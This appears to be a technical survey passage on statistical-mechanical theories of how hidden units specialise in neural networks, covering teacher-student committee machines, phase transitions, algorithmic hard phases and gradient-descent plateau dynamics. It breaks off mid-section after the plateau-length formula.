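# Statistical-mechanical accounts of emergent specialisation in neural networks, and their limits as explanations of what trained models learn

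## Specialised units and the terms borrowed from physics

Specialisation in a neural network is the process by which units that began training alike come to do different jobs. A unit is a small computing element, such as an artificial neuron. Nobody assigns units their jobs, and training only adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, to reduce the network's error. Since the early 1990s physicists have studied specialisation with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the bulk behaviour of matter, such as the freezing of water, from the statistics of its particles. More recently, researchers have also searched large trained networks, including language models, for patterns that physicists know from bulk matter.

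A two-layer network shows the process in its simplest form. Suppose 1,000 input numbers feed two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own 1,000 weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The network's output is the sum of the two results. A second network of the same shape, whose two units respond to two unrelated patterns, A and B, supplies the training labels. At the start, both hidden units have random weights and barely respond to either pattern. Training first moves both towards the same blend of A and B, because the blend lowers the error somewhat and the units differ very little. Progress then stalls until a small accidental difference between the units grows. One unit comes to respond to A and the other to B, and the error falls steeply. *Analysis of Dropout in Online Learning* (2017) reports a simulation of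 this type of network, also with 1,000 inputs, in which the error went through a long plateau with very slow improvement, then dropped suddenly once the hidden units had divided the task.

### Response and causal effect

A specialised unit is a neuron or attention head that has come to respond to, or affect, one part of the task much more than its peers do. An attention head is a component of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that selects which other words are used to process a given word. Responding and affecting are different properties, and researchers measure them differently.

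A unit's selectivity is how much its response differs between kinds of input. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured it with an index that is high when a unit is much more active for one class of input than for the rest. The index misses some useful units, since a unit with a little information about every class scores low. A unit's causal effect is how the network's output changes when someone interferes with the unit, usually by ablation, which removes the unit's contribution. A gentler version, mean ablation, replaces the unit's activation with its average over many inputs, so the rest of the network still receives a value of ordinary size.

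The two measures agree poorly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that ablating most neurons of an image classifier individually barely changes its accuracy, and that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of the damage. Some of this disagreement arises because overall accuracy is insensitive to damage confined to one class. In a task with a thousand equally common classes, removing a unit could wipe out one class entirely and lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured accuracy class by class and found selectivity a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance. The correlation in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* is weaker, with a magnitude of about 0.22 for the worst-hit class. Some highly selective units were critical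 for one class, but many others were dispensable.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units. As *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objects, removing a unit from a trained network tests only whether the network relies on that unit now. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity was necessary by penalising class selectivity during training. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks did not need it, and learning it sometimes impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, reports that suppressing selectivity in the early epochs, the first passes through the training data, does impair learning. Selective units may help a network to get started and matter less afterwards, but in either case, knowing what activates a neuron does not establish its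 function.

Units can differ without having specialised in anything. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a simplified model of attention heads and found that, in one regime at weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights), two heads grow apart by fitting chance patterns in the training set. Both heads still have the same relation to the real features of the data, and the difference between them does not help pick out another feature.

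### A few overlaps in place of many weights

The two-unit network above has 2,000 weights. Statistical mechanics replaces them with a few summary numbers. This is easiest in the teacher-student setting, where one network (the teacher) labels the training data and another (the student) learns from the labels. Because researchers know the teacher's weights, they can measure how close each student unit is to each teacher unit. They use the overlap, the normalised inner product of two units' weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. R denotes the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit, and Q the overlap between two student units. A student unit that points exactly halfway between teacher units A and B has an R of about 0.71 with each. Once it has settled on A, its R is 1 with A and 0 with B.

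With the lengths of the weight vectors fixed, two student units and two teacher units give four values of R and one of Q, whether the input has a thousand components or a million. For a given teacher, these five overlaps are enough to determine the expected error on new data. Each hidden unit receives a sum of very many small random contributions, so Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, could use the central limit theorem to treat the sums in student and teacher as jointly Gaussian. Covariances completely determine a zero-mean Gaussian, and here they are the overlaps.

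This argument assumes that the components of each input are random and independent, which is not true of photographs or sentences. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) have since extended a theory of this kind to correlated inputs and tested it on images of handwritten digits.

Exchanging the two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. This permutation symmetry gives a layer of ten hidden units more than 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. The student's state has the same symmetry as long as every student unit is equally similar to every teacher unit. It loses that symmetry at the specialisation transition, when each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking because nothing in the task favours one arrangement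 over another. Chance differences in the starting weights determine which student unit aligns with which teacher unit. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada attribute the plateau in training to the same symmetry.

### Phases and transitions

Thériault, in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, a doctoral thesis of the academic year 2024/2025, compares the regimes of a neural network, such as uninformative and specialised, to the gaseous, liquid and solid states of matter. An order parameter is a summary number that tells such phases apart by being zero in one and non-zero in another. For a magnet it is the net magnetisation, which vanishes above a certain temperature. For the two-unit student it is Δ, the difference between a unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and its overlap with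 the other one. A control parameter is the quantity that someone varies to bring the transition about: temperature for the magnet and, for the student, usually the sample ratio s, the number of training examples divided by the input dimension d. (Many papers write α for this ratio.)

*Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026) points out that in ordinary matter, a symmetry under shifts in space usually relates the particles to one another, and the order parameter measures how well they line up. The paper questions whether it is meaningful to ask if distinct neurons are "aligned" in this way. Overlaps with a teacher network avoid this difficulty because they compare each unit with a known target. A language model trained on text has no teacher network to compare with, so choosing an order parameter becomes a real problem.

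The free energy determines which phase occurs. It is the function whose minimum gives the typical state of a large system, and for a network it weighs fit to the data against the number of weight settings that achieve that fit. The calculation treats training as a random process with a temperature 1/β, where a higher temperature means noisier training. In the high-temperature limit, which Biehl and colleagues used because it simplifies the mathematics, the quantity to minimise is

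F = β s ε − H

where ε is the error expected on new data and H, the entropy, is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that have the given overlaps, divided by d. Weight settings that closely match the teacher are rare, so H is low for them. With few examples the entropy outweighs the error, and the minimum lies at a state in which all values of R are equal. As s grows, the error term counts for more, until the lower error of a specialised state makes up for its rarity. Nothing in the equation refers to training steps. It gives the state that a long, noisy training process would settle into, given that much data.

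Transitions differ in how the minimum moves. Near a continuous, or second-order, transition, F often has the form aΔ² + bΔ⁴, with b positive. While a is positive, the minimum is at Δ = 0. When a becomes negative, the minimum moves to Δ² = −a/2b, so the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, in proportion to the square root of the distance past the transition. Iron also gains its magnetisation without a jump as it cools. At a first-order transition, a separate minimum forms away from zero and becomes the lower of the two, so the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. The old state can persist past the transition, as when water stays liquid below its freezing point. Both types occur in networks. In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) found a continuous transition for a network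 with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The same network with an S-shaped activation function has a first-order transition.

Criticality is the state of a system at a continuous transition, where fluctuations occur at all scales. In a magnet at that point, patches of every size, made up of aligned atoms, form and disappear. A critical system is also extremely sensitive to small disturbances, and Catteau and colleagues propose using this sensitivity to detect such transitions. They trained BERT, an early language model, on datasets of different sizes, and repeated runs varied more near the dataset size at which attention heads devoted to syntax emerged.

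Universality means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale detail. The square-root growth of Δ is an example. Biehl and colleagues found it for two hidden units with an S-shaped activation function, and Afanah and Rosenow found it for very many hidden units with ReLU. Universality lets theorists learn about a complicated system from a simple one, but it also makes it hard to infer a mechanism from a measured exponent, because many mechanisms share the same exponent.

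All of these transitions are strictly sharp only in the thermodynamic limit, where the system is infinitely large. The water in a kettle has so many molecules that its boiling point looks perfectly sharp, whereas a cluster of fifty molecules changes gradually. Theorists of neural networks take the limit by letting the input dimension and the number of examples go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Real networks are finite, so Catteau and colleagues concede that their BERT experiments cannot by themselves establish a phase transition.

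Power laws and heavy tails belong to statistics as much as to physics. A quantity y follows a power law in x when y is proportional to a fixed power of x, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The standard example is word frequency, since the tenth most common word in a long text occurs very roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are far more frequent than a Gaussian would allow, as with personal wealth but not human height. Many heavy tails are power laws, in which the density at a value x falls off as x to the power −α and the probability of exceeding x falls off as x to the power −(α − 1). The density exponent is α, and the tail index is α − 1. If α is 3, a tenfold larger x has a density 1,000 times lower, but the chance of exceeding it is only 100 times lower. Physicists associate power laws with criticality because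 fluctuations at a critical point occur at all sizes, with no typical size, but many processes far from any phase transition also produce power laws.

### Solvable models and observed signatures

Two lines of work use this vocabulary. The first derives specialisation in solvable models, which simplify the network and data enough for theorists to calculate the outcome. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues trace the history of this work in *Neural networks* (2023), from John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory to the committee machine, a two-layer network with fixed output weights like the one described above. Barbier and colleagues study networks with several layers whose width grows with the input dimension. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) follows the training of wide two-layer networks step by step.

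Within such a model the phase transition is literal, with a free energy, a control parameter and a limit of infinite size. Many of the derivations rest on the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, and on symmetry assumptions that theorists have proved only in some cases, though simulations often agree with the results. The larger doubt is how much carries over to the networks people use. Most of these calculations also describe only the end state of training. Barbier and colleagues, for example, state that their theory does not cover how learning occurs during training.

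The other line of work looks for patterns known from physics in networks that are already trained. In Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, for instance, good training drives weight spectra (the distributions of the eigenvalues of weight matrices multiplied by their transposes) towards power laws. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, drew on this theory to study "rare-token neurons", a small group of neurons in language models that have an unusually large effect on the prediction of uncommon words. They ranked neurons by the effect of mean ablation, found that part of the ranking follows a power law, and compared the point where the power law stops holding to a second-order phase transition.

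This line of work studies real networks, but it is doubtful that the terms it borrows from physics apply. A neuron's rank is not a control parameter, since nobody varies it to bring about a change, and a curve of ablation effects is not a free energy. The resemblance to physics could still be meaningful, but showing that would require a separate argument.

### Three claims to keep apart

In this literature, "explain" can mean at least three things. The most modest is describing a pattern by finding a formula or category that fits the measurements, as a power law fits part of Liu and colleagues' ranking. A description can be accurate without a theory behind it. It has to fit better than rival curves, and the pattern should recur in other networks.

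To predict when units specialise, a theory has to give in advance the amount of data or training at which the change will occur. Solvable models do this for their own idealised networks. Catteau and colleagues computed thresholds for their simplified attention model, and simulations with a few thousand input dimensions matched them. They also showed that syntactic heads in BERT emerge over a characteristic range of dataset sizes, but they compared this result with the theory only qualitatively and did not calculate where the range should lie.

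To explain what units specialise in, a theory must derive the features they come to detect. In the teacher-student setting, those features are set in advance, because the student's units align with those of a teacher that the modeller chose. Theory can still predict the order in which features are learned. In the model of Catteau and colleagues, heads pick up strong features of the data with fewer examples than weak ones, and in that of Barbier and colleagues, the student first recovers the teacher units with the largest output weights. But both calculations assume the list of features. If patterns A and B were rotated together into two quite different patterns, still at right angles to each other, and the random inputs favoured no direction, the free energy and the critical number of examples would stay the same, although the hidden units would now detect something else.

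## How much data a small network needs before its hidden units specialise

The committee machine is a two-layer network in which K hidden units all receive the same d inputs, and training changes only their incoming weights. In its original form, each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its weighted sum of the inputs, and the network outputs the majority vote. The soft committee machine, the example in the previous section, uses a continuous activation function instead and outputs the sum of the hidden units' values. In both, K is much smaller than d. Theorists can calculate how many examples a student network of either kind needs before its hidden units specialise. With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the original machine needs about twice as many examples as inputs. With many hidden units, the number it needs grows in proportion to K, and the best known algorithms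 may need far more.

### From weights to overlaps

Equilibrium theory assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given the training data. If training adds random noise to each weight update and runs for long enough, the student's weights follow the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a setting is proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the total error on the training set and 1/β is the temperature. At infinite temperature all settings are equally likely, and at low temperature nearly all the probability lies on settings with a small training error.

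The posterior distribution in Bayesian statistics has the same form. It is proportional to the prior, a distribution over the weights the teacher might have, multiplied by the probability of the observed labels under each setting of the weights. If the labels contain no noise, only settings that reproduce every training label have nonzero posterior probability. If the teacher's weights were drawn from the prior, averaging predictions over the posterior gives the smallest expected squared error that any method could achieve with those data, so a threshold in the posterior limits every learning method.

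To find the typical state, theorists group all weight settings that have the same overlaps. Every setting in a group has the same expected error ε on new data, and the volume of the group is exp(dH), where H is the entropy. In the high-temperature limit, where the temperature and the number of examples are both very large, the training error of a typical setting is ε times the number of examples. The total probability of a group is then proportional to exp(−dF), with F = βsε − H as in the previous section. Because d multiplies F, almost all the probability lies on the overlaps that minimise F when d is large. For example, if d is 10,000 and two groups differ in F by 0.01, the group with the lower F is e^100 times as probable as the other.

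Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, carried out this calculation for soft committee machines whose weight vectors have a fixed length. Take two hidden units with an S-shaped activation function. Let R be a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, R′ its overlap with the other teacher unit, and Q the overlap between the two student units. Then

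ε = 1/3 + (1/π)[arcsin(Q/2) − 2 arcsin(R/2) − 2 arcsin(R′/2)]

H = ½ ln[1 + Q − (R + R′)²] + ½ ln[1 − Q − (R − R′)²]

Without data, F equals −H, and its minimum lies where all three overlaps are zero. Even a little data makes R and R′ positive, because the error falls in direct proportion to a small overlap, whereas the entropy falls only with its square. The two overlaps grow together at first. Now suppose that they move apart by an amount Δ while their sum stays the same. The benefit of a larger R and the harm of a smaller R′ almost cancel. What remains is a small reduction in error, proportional to Δ², which arises because the arcsine curve gets steeper as it rises. The entropy also falls in proportion to Δ². The balance between the two is the coefficient of Δ² in F:

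a = 1/[2(1 − Q)] − βs r/[16π(1 − r²/4)^(3/2)]

where r is the common value of R and R′ in the symmetric state. The first term is the entropy that the student loses when its units separate, and the second is the reduction in error, which s multiplies. At small s, a is positive and the symmetric state is stable. It reaches zero when r is about 0.48, Q is close to zero and βs is about 47, which agrees with the critical value that Oostwal and colleagues report, 23.7 for each of the two hidden units. Beyond that point the units specialise.

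The figure of 47 is not a number of examples per input, because β is tiny in this limit and s is correspondingly huge. Finding that number requires a calculation at realistic temperatures, where a typical student fits its training examples better than new ones, so theorists need the replica method to average over training sets. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, did this for the posterior and proved the resulting formula under one technical assumption that they could not prove.

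### Two voting units

The two-unit network of Aubin and colleagues outputs sign[sign(h₁) + sign(h₂)], where h₁ and h₂ are the weighted sums of the two hidden units and sign(0) = 0. The label is +1 or −1 when the units agree and 0 when they disagree, so about half of all inputs are labelled 0. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the student has the right architecture and prior.

When the weights are Gaussian too, the specialisation transition is continuous and lies at s ≈ 2.04, or about 20,400 examples for 10,000 inputs. With fewer examples, the best estimates of the teacher's two weight vectors are identical. With more, the estimates differ and the error falls quickly. (Strictly, the posterior always gives the same probability to both arrangements of the hidden units, so an average over all of it would never distinguish them. Theorists break the tie with a vanishingly small hint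 about the teacher, much as a very weak magnetic field decides which way a piece of iron magnetises.)

An algorithm may not reach this optimum in a reasonable time. Aubin and colleagues adapted approximate message passing (AMP), which alternates between estimating the weights and estimating the hidden units' sums for each example. For large d, theory can predict AMP's overlaps after each iteration. Simulations with 10,000 inputs, averaged over ten random problems, agreed closely with these predictions. For Gaussian weights, AMP specialised at the same ratio, 2.04.

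When every weight is +1 or −1, the teacher can be identified exactly. Each label is 0 with probability 1/2 and +1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each, so it carries at most 1.5 bits. The teacher has 2d unknown bits, so no method can identify it with s below 4/3. According to Aubin and colleagues, the actual threshold is s ≈ 1.54, where the optimal error jumps to zero. AMP's estimates of the two units begin to differ at s ≈ 1.58, without a jump, and its error drops to zero only at s ≈ 1.99. Between 1.54 and 1.99, AMP fails to recover the teacher even though the examples determine it.

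A network with one hidden unit has no specialisation transition, since there is no other unit for it to differ from. Linear hidden units never specialise either, however many there are. If the network adds h₁ and h₂, its output depends on the weights only through the sum of the two weight vectors. Subtracting any vector from one unit's weights and adding it to the other's leaves every label unchanged, so the labels contain no information about how the sum divides between the units. The entropy then favours equal overlaps at every s. Aubin and colleagues show that this remains true when a nonlinear function then acts on the sum, so specialisation requires a nonlinearity inside the hidden units.

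### Many voting units and the hard phase

A committee with K hidden units has Kd weights, so the natural measure of data is the number of examples per weight, s/K. In the early 1990s, Holm Schwarze and John Hertz studied large committees of voting units and found a discontinuous transition to specialisation. For Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues calculated that a specialised state first appears at s/K ≈ 7.17 and replaces the symmetric state as the typical state of the posterior at s/K ≈ 7.65.

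Before the transition the error levels off at about 0.28. Aubin and colleagues measure it as half the mean squared difference between the label and the posterior's average prediction, which in this network equals the share of inputs mislabelled by a student drawn at random from the posterior. On the plateau such a student has learned the average direction of the teacher's units but not how they differ, so it mislabels about 28% of inputs. The optimal error drops abruptly at the transition, and with more data it approaches 1.25K/s, or about 0.025 at 50 examples per weight.

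AMP does not make this jump. At a first-order transition the old state remains a local minimum, and an algorithm that starts there and improves its estimates gradually can stay there. In a large committee, the symmetric state remains locally stable at least as long as s is much smaller than K². With 100 hidden units, about 765 examples per input are enough in principle, but K² is 10,000. Theorists call the range between these scales a hard phase, meaning that the data suffice but no known efficient algorithm can use them. The upper end of this range is uncertain because Aubin and colleagues did not calculate the constant that multiplies K², or confirm that AMP escapes at that scale.

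AMP's failure does not prove that every efficient algorithm must fail. Theorists conjecture that AMP is the best polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this type, and Aubin and colleagues report that no other method had beaten it in comparable models. They also note that discovering a hard phase in other problems prompted researchers to design algorithms that reached the predicted thresholds.

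### Activation functions

The shape of the free energy near the symmetric state decides whether an algorithm gets trapped there, and that shape depends on the activation function. The comparison is easiest for a soft committee with very many units in the high-temperature limit. Suppose every student unit has overlap R with its own teacher unit and only weak overlaps with the rest. Relative to the symmetric state, specialisation lowers the error by

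[2 arcsin(R/2) − R]/π for S-shaped units

[√(1 − R²) + R arcsin R − 1]/(2π) for ReLU units

In both cases it lowers the entropy per unit by −½ ln(1 − R²), or about R²/2 when R is small. Multiplying the reduction in error by βs/K puts the two effects on the same scale.

For S-shaped units, the reduction in error at small R is approximately R³/(24π), while the entropy term raises F in proportion to R². Slight alignment therefore always raises F, however large βs/K is. Only strong alignment can lower F, and it first does so at βs/K ≈ 69, where R jumps from zero to about 0.75. For ReLU units, the reduction in error at small R is approximately R²/(4π), the same power of R as the entropy term. Once βs/K passes 2π, even the slightest alignment lowers F, and R grows continuously from zero. Both thresholds agree with those of Oostwal and colleagues, who found continuous transitions in ReLU networks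 of every size they examined.

For S-shaped units, Biehl and colleagues had already found in 1998 that the transition is continuous with two hidden units and discontinuous with three or more. With two units, exchanging R and R′ only relabels the units, so F cannot contain odd powers of Δ, such as the cubic term that produces the jump. With five units, a specialised state appears at βs/K ≈ 44.3 and becomes the global minimum at 46.6, but the symmetric state remains a local minimum until 62.8. There it is replaced by an anti-specialised state, in which each student unit overlaps less with one teacher unit than with all the others. This state generalises poorly and persists however much data the student receives.

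ReLU networks also have an anti-specialised state, but theirs is surprisingly accurate. For any number x, max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). A student unit that points in the opposite direction to a teacher unit supplies max(0, −x), and small contributions from all the other student units supply x. As K grows, this state becomes as accurate as the specialised one. A student can reproduce its teacher's function almost perfectly even when the overlaps between corresponding units are close to −1, so low overlaps do not always mean that the student has failed to learn.

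Oostwal and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 50 inputs, four hidden units and a moderate temperature. The competing states appeared as expected, with similar errors for ReLU units and very different ones for S-shaped units. The researchers started each run with a slight bias towards one of the states, so the simulations confirm that the states exist but don't show how often ordinary training reaches them. They suggest that ReLU networks should be easier to train because these networks have no high-error state to get stuck in. The thresholds of 2π and 69 are not themselves evidence for this, because multiplying an activation function by a constant changes its threshold.

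The activation function also matters in networks about as wide as their input. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) gives examples with no transition, a continuous transition and a discontinuous transition. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) predicts that units with a quadratic activation function specialise only if the weights take discrete values.

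### Weight decay

The calculations for soft committees so far fix the length of every student weight vector to that of the teacher's, which gives the student part of the answer. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* (Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, 1999) removed this constraint for S-shaped units in the high-temperature limit. The weights then grow without bound. Very long weight vectors cause only a limited error because an S-shaped function saturates, but the volume of available weight settings keeps increasing with their length, so the gain in entropy always outweighs the error. Weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, prevents this growth.

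With weak weight decay, even a single hidden unit undergoes a first-order transition. At a scaled penalty of 0.001, the unit starts with a very long weight vector and a large error. At βs ≈ 15, a state with a shorter vector and a much smaller error becomes the stable one. The transition disappears once the penalty reaches about 0.006. Since a single unit cannot specialise, an abrupt drop in error is not in itself a sign of specialisation.

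In networks with several units, the length and direction of the weight vectors can change separately. Ahr and colleagues found both specialised and unspecialised states, each with either long or short weight vectors. For very many units and a penalty of 0.0001, the student's weight vectors change from long to short at βs/K ≈ 22, while its units are still all alike, and the units specialise only at βs/K ≈ 88.

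Ahr and colleagues also found an anti-specialised phase with long weight vectors. In a network of three hidden units, it develops continuously out of the unspecialised phase at βs/K ≈ 15. With two units it would be the same as the specialised phase, because R and R′ are interchangeable, and in the limit of very many units it does not exist. They expect it only in networks with a small number of units, starting at three.

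### Minimising the training error

In practice, people train networks to minimise the training error, which corresponds to a temperature close to zero. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case, known as empirical risk minimisation, with general activation functions and weight decay. It covers networks that have many hidden units, but far fewer hidden units than inputs.

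At moderate temperatures, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also find a continuous transition for ReLU units and a discontinuous one for S-shaped units, but near zero temperature they find that both are discontinuous. The smooth ReLU transition is therefore a property of noisy training with plentiful data, and the suggestion that ReLU networks avoid trapping is less well supported than it was in 2019.

There is also a memorisation state, which the high-temperature theory does not capture. Comparing two students trained on the same examples from different starting points reveals it. Their corresponding hidden units resemble each other but have no particular relation to any teacher unit. The units have stopped being interchangeable because they fit peculiarities of the training set, much as the two attention heads in Catteau and colleagues' model became different by fitting chance patterns. Near zero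 temperature, with little weight decay, this is the typical state just before specialisation. Broken permutation symmetry is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned real structure in its task.

The memorisation state also affects how strong weight decay should be. With few examples, strong weight decay works best because it keeps the units alike and prevents memorisation. Once there are enough examples for specialisation, the best strength drops abruptly to a level weak enough for the units to align with the teacher but strong enough to suppress memorisation. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues calculated this for S-shaped units with slightly noisy labels.

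In the simulations, with ten hidden units and 500 inputs, gradient descent behaved as the theory predicts for the memorisation state but specialised only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units and 2.5 for S-shaped units, well past the calculated transitions. With noiseless labels, the best possible error reaches zero at one example per weight, which is 5,000 examples for this network. Gradient descent needed about 11,500 to 12,500 examples to begin specialising. Noisy gradient descent also specialised late from a random start, but when it started close to the teacher's weights, it stayed specialised with far fewer examples per weight, as expected near a first-order transition.

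The results above are for regression, where the labels are real numbers. In classification, with S-shaped or ReLU hidden units and a sign function applied to the output, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues find that the units specialise continuously when the number of examples is proportional to d rather than to Kd. Voting units in the same task specialise abruptly and need a number of examples proportional to Kd, so the number of weights alone does not determine how much data specialisation takes.

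### Random inputs, a matched teacher and equilibrium

Every threshold in this section depends on the assumption that the components of each input are independent random numbers. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call this a key limitation of their analysis. Aubin and colleagues expect that AMP would have trouble converging when inputs are less random and would need modification. We therefore can't use s ≈ 2.04 to calculate how many photographs a two-unit network would need to specialise.

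The student also has the same number of hidden units and the same activation function as its teacher, along with the correct output weights, so a perfect solution exists, with one student unit for each teacher unit. Oostwal and colleagues leave students that are smaller or larger than their teacher to future work. Aubin and colleagues conjecture that extra hidden units would not get AMP out of the hard phase, but their proof does not extend easily to that case. Most of the calculations also assume that all student units specialise to the same degree at the same time. This rules out partial specialisation, in which some units align with the teacher while the rest remain alike, although Oostwal and colleagues expect such states in large networks.

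The thresholds hold only for training that has reached equilibrium. Near a first-order transition, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the starting weights then matter more than the free energy. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suspect that the equilibrium calculation also needs refinement in this regime, because the arrangement of low-error states may be more complex than it assumes. Oostwal and colleagues regard the plateaus seen during training as the counterpart of these transitions, but the length of a plateau cannot be calculated from the free energy.

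## How gradient descent separates identical hidden units

Theorists calculate the length of the plateau in a soft committee machine from a theory of online learning, in which each training step changes the weights slightly using one new example that is never reused. *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (Saad and Solla, 1995) develops this theory for students and teachers with any number of hidden units. When the input dimension is large, the overlaps follow deterministic equations, although the examples are random. The equations show that hidden units separate because small differences between their starting weights grow exponentially. The starting weights and the learning rate therefore affect when the units specialise, as well as the number of examples.

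### Equations for the overlaps

The student has K hidden units and the teacher has M, all with the activation function g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The student's weight vectors can change in length, so R and Q are unnormalised inner products here. R_in is the inner product of the weight vectors of student unit i and teacher unit n. Q_ik is the same for student units i and k, so Q_ii is the squared length of student unit i's weight vector.

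For an input vector ξ, let x_i be the weighted sum in student unit i and y_n the one in teacher unit n. Gradient descent adds (η/d) δ_i ξ to the weights of student unit i, where η is the learning rate and

δ_i = g′(x_i) × (teacher's output − student's output)

The inner product of this change with the weights of teacher unit n is (η/d) δ_i y_n, so R_in changes by that amount. A single example moves an overlap by something of order 1/d, and a noticeable change takes about d examples. By then the random parts of the individual changes have mostly cancelled, and only their average matters. If s, the number of examples so far divided by d, measures time, the result is

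dR_in/ds = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩

dQ_ik/ds = η⟨δ_i x_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

where angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The η² term comes from the squared length of the weight change and hardly matters at a small learning rate. Because the sums in student and teacher are jointly Gaussian, the averages depend only on the overlaps, and Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give explicit formulas for them. With two student units and two teacher units, the whole training process reduces to seven numbers (four values of R and three of Q), however many inputs there are.

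Saad and Solla's derivation was heuristic. Goldt, Advani and colleagues proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) that over any fixed interval of s, the expected gap between the predicted and actual overlaps shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A single training run with 784 inputs and four teacher units followed the calculated curves closely. The proof requires a bounded, smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also does not guarantee the exact moment of specialisation from random starting weights, because the initial differences between the units are of order 1/√d, no larger than the error the theorem allows.

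### The plateau and the escape from it

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved the equations numerically for three student units, three teacher units and η = 0.1. As in the earlier example with patterns A and B, the error falls quickly, plateaus for a long time while all nine student-teacher overlaps are close to one value, and falls again as each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. In this last stage, the overlaps approach those of a perfect copy of the teacher exponentially fast.

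The plateau forms around a fixed point of the equations, a state in which no overlap changes. When K = M and the learning rate is small, it lies at

Q = 1/(2K − 1) and R = 1/√(K(2K − 1))

with the same Q for every pair of student units and for each unit with itself. The fixed point is unstable in the direction that separates the units, just as a ball on a saddle can rest at the centre but will roll off sideways after the slightest push.

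Student units on the plateau are alike only in their relation to the teacher. Saad and Solla found that each unit's weight vector has a random component orthogonal to all the teacher's weight vectors, and that these components are typically uncorrelated between units. The components raise the plateau error without contributing anything useful to the output. A larger learning rate makes them longer, whereas a very small one tends to eliminate them.

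### Two student units and two teacher units

The case K = M = 2 can be followed with a pocket calculator. The expected error, defined as half the mean squared difference between the outputs, is

ε = (1/π)[Σ arcsin(Q_ik/√((1 + Q_ii)(1 + Q_kk))) + π/3 − 2 Σ arcsin(R_in/√(2(1 + Q_ii)))]

where each sum has four terms and π/3 is the teacher's own contribution. If all the student's weights are zero, both sums vanish and the error is 1/3.

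At the plateau, Q = 1/3 and R = 1/√6, or about 0.41, so every arcsine has the argument 1/4. The first sum is 4 arcsin(1/4), or 1.0107, and the term in R is twice that, 2.0214. Since π/3 = 1.0472, the bracket is 1.0107 + 1.0472 − 2.0214 = 0.0365, and the error is about 0.0116. If each student unit instead copies its own teacher unit, R and Q are both the identity matrix, the bracket is π/3 + π/3 − 2π/3, and the error is zero.

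The plateau error is 3.5% of the error with zero weights, so the student has learned most of the task before its units differ. Both of its weight vectors point exactly halfway between the teacher's, but have length 0.58 instead of 1. This length is the best possible for a student that responds only to the sum of the teacher's two patterns, because for any given value of that sum, y₁ + y₂, the two student units together produce exactly the teacher's average output. The remaining error of 0.0116 comes from the part of the teacher's output that depends on how the sum divides between the patterns, and the student can reduce it only by making its units different.

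Now suppose that unit 1 leans slightly towards pattern A and unit 2 slightly towards pattern B. Unit 2 covers less of A than before, so the remaining error contains more of A, and the next updates push unit 1 further towards it. The same happens to unit 2 with B. Let Δ be the difference between a unit's two overlaps, as in the equilibrium theory. While Δ is small, Saad and Solla's equations give

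Δ(s) = Δ₀ exp(ηs/τ), with τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2)

where Δ₀ is the initial difference. For two units, τ is about 15.2.

This growth barely reduces the error at first because, as in the equilibrium calculation, the reduction is proportional to Δ². Expanding the error formula gives a reduction of about 0.033Δ². When a unit's overlaps have reached 0.46 and 0.36, Δ is 0.1, but the error is less than 3% below its plateau value. The steep fall that follows looks sudden on an error curve, although Δ has been growing at a constant exponential rate all along.

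### What sets the length of the plateau

If Δ₁ is the difference at which the change becomes visible, the plateau lasts for

s ≈ (τ/η) ln(Δ₁/Δ₀)

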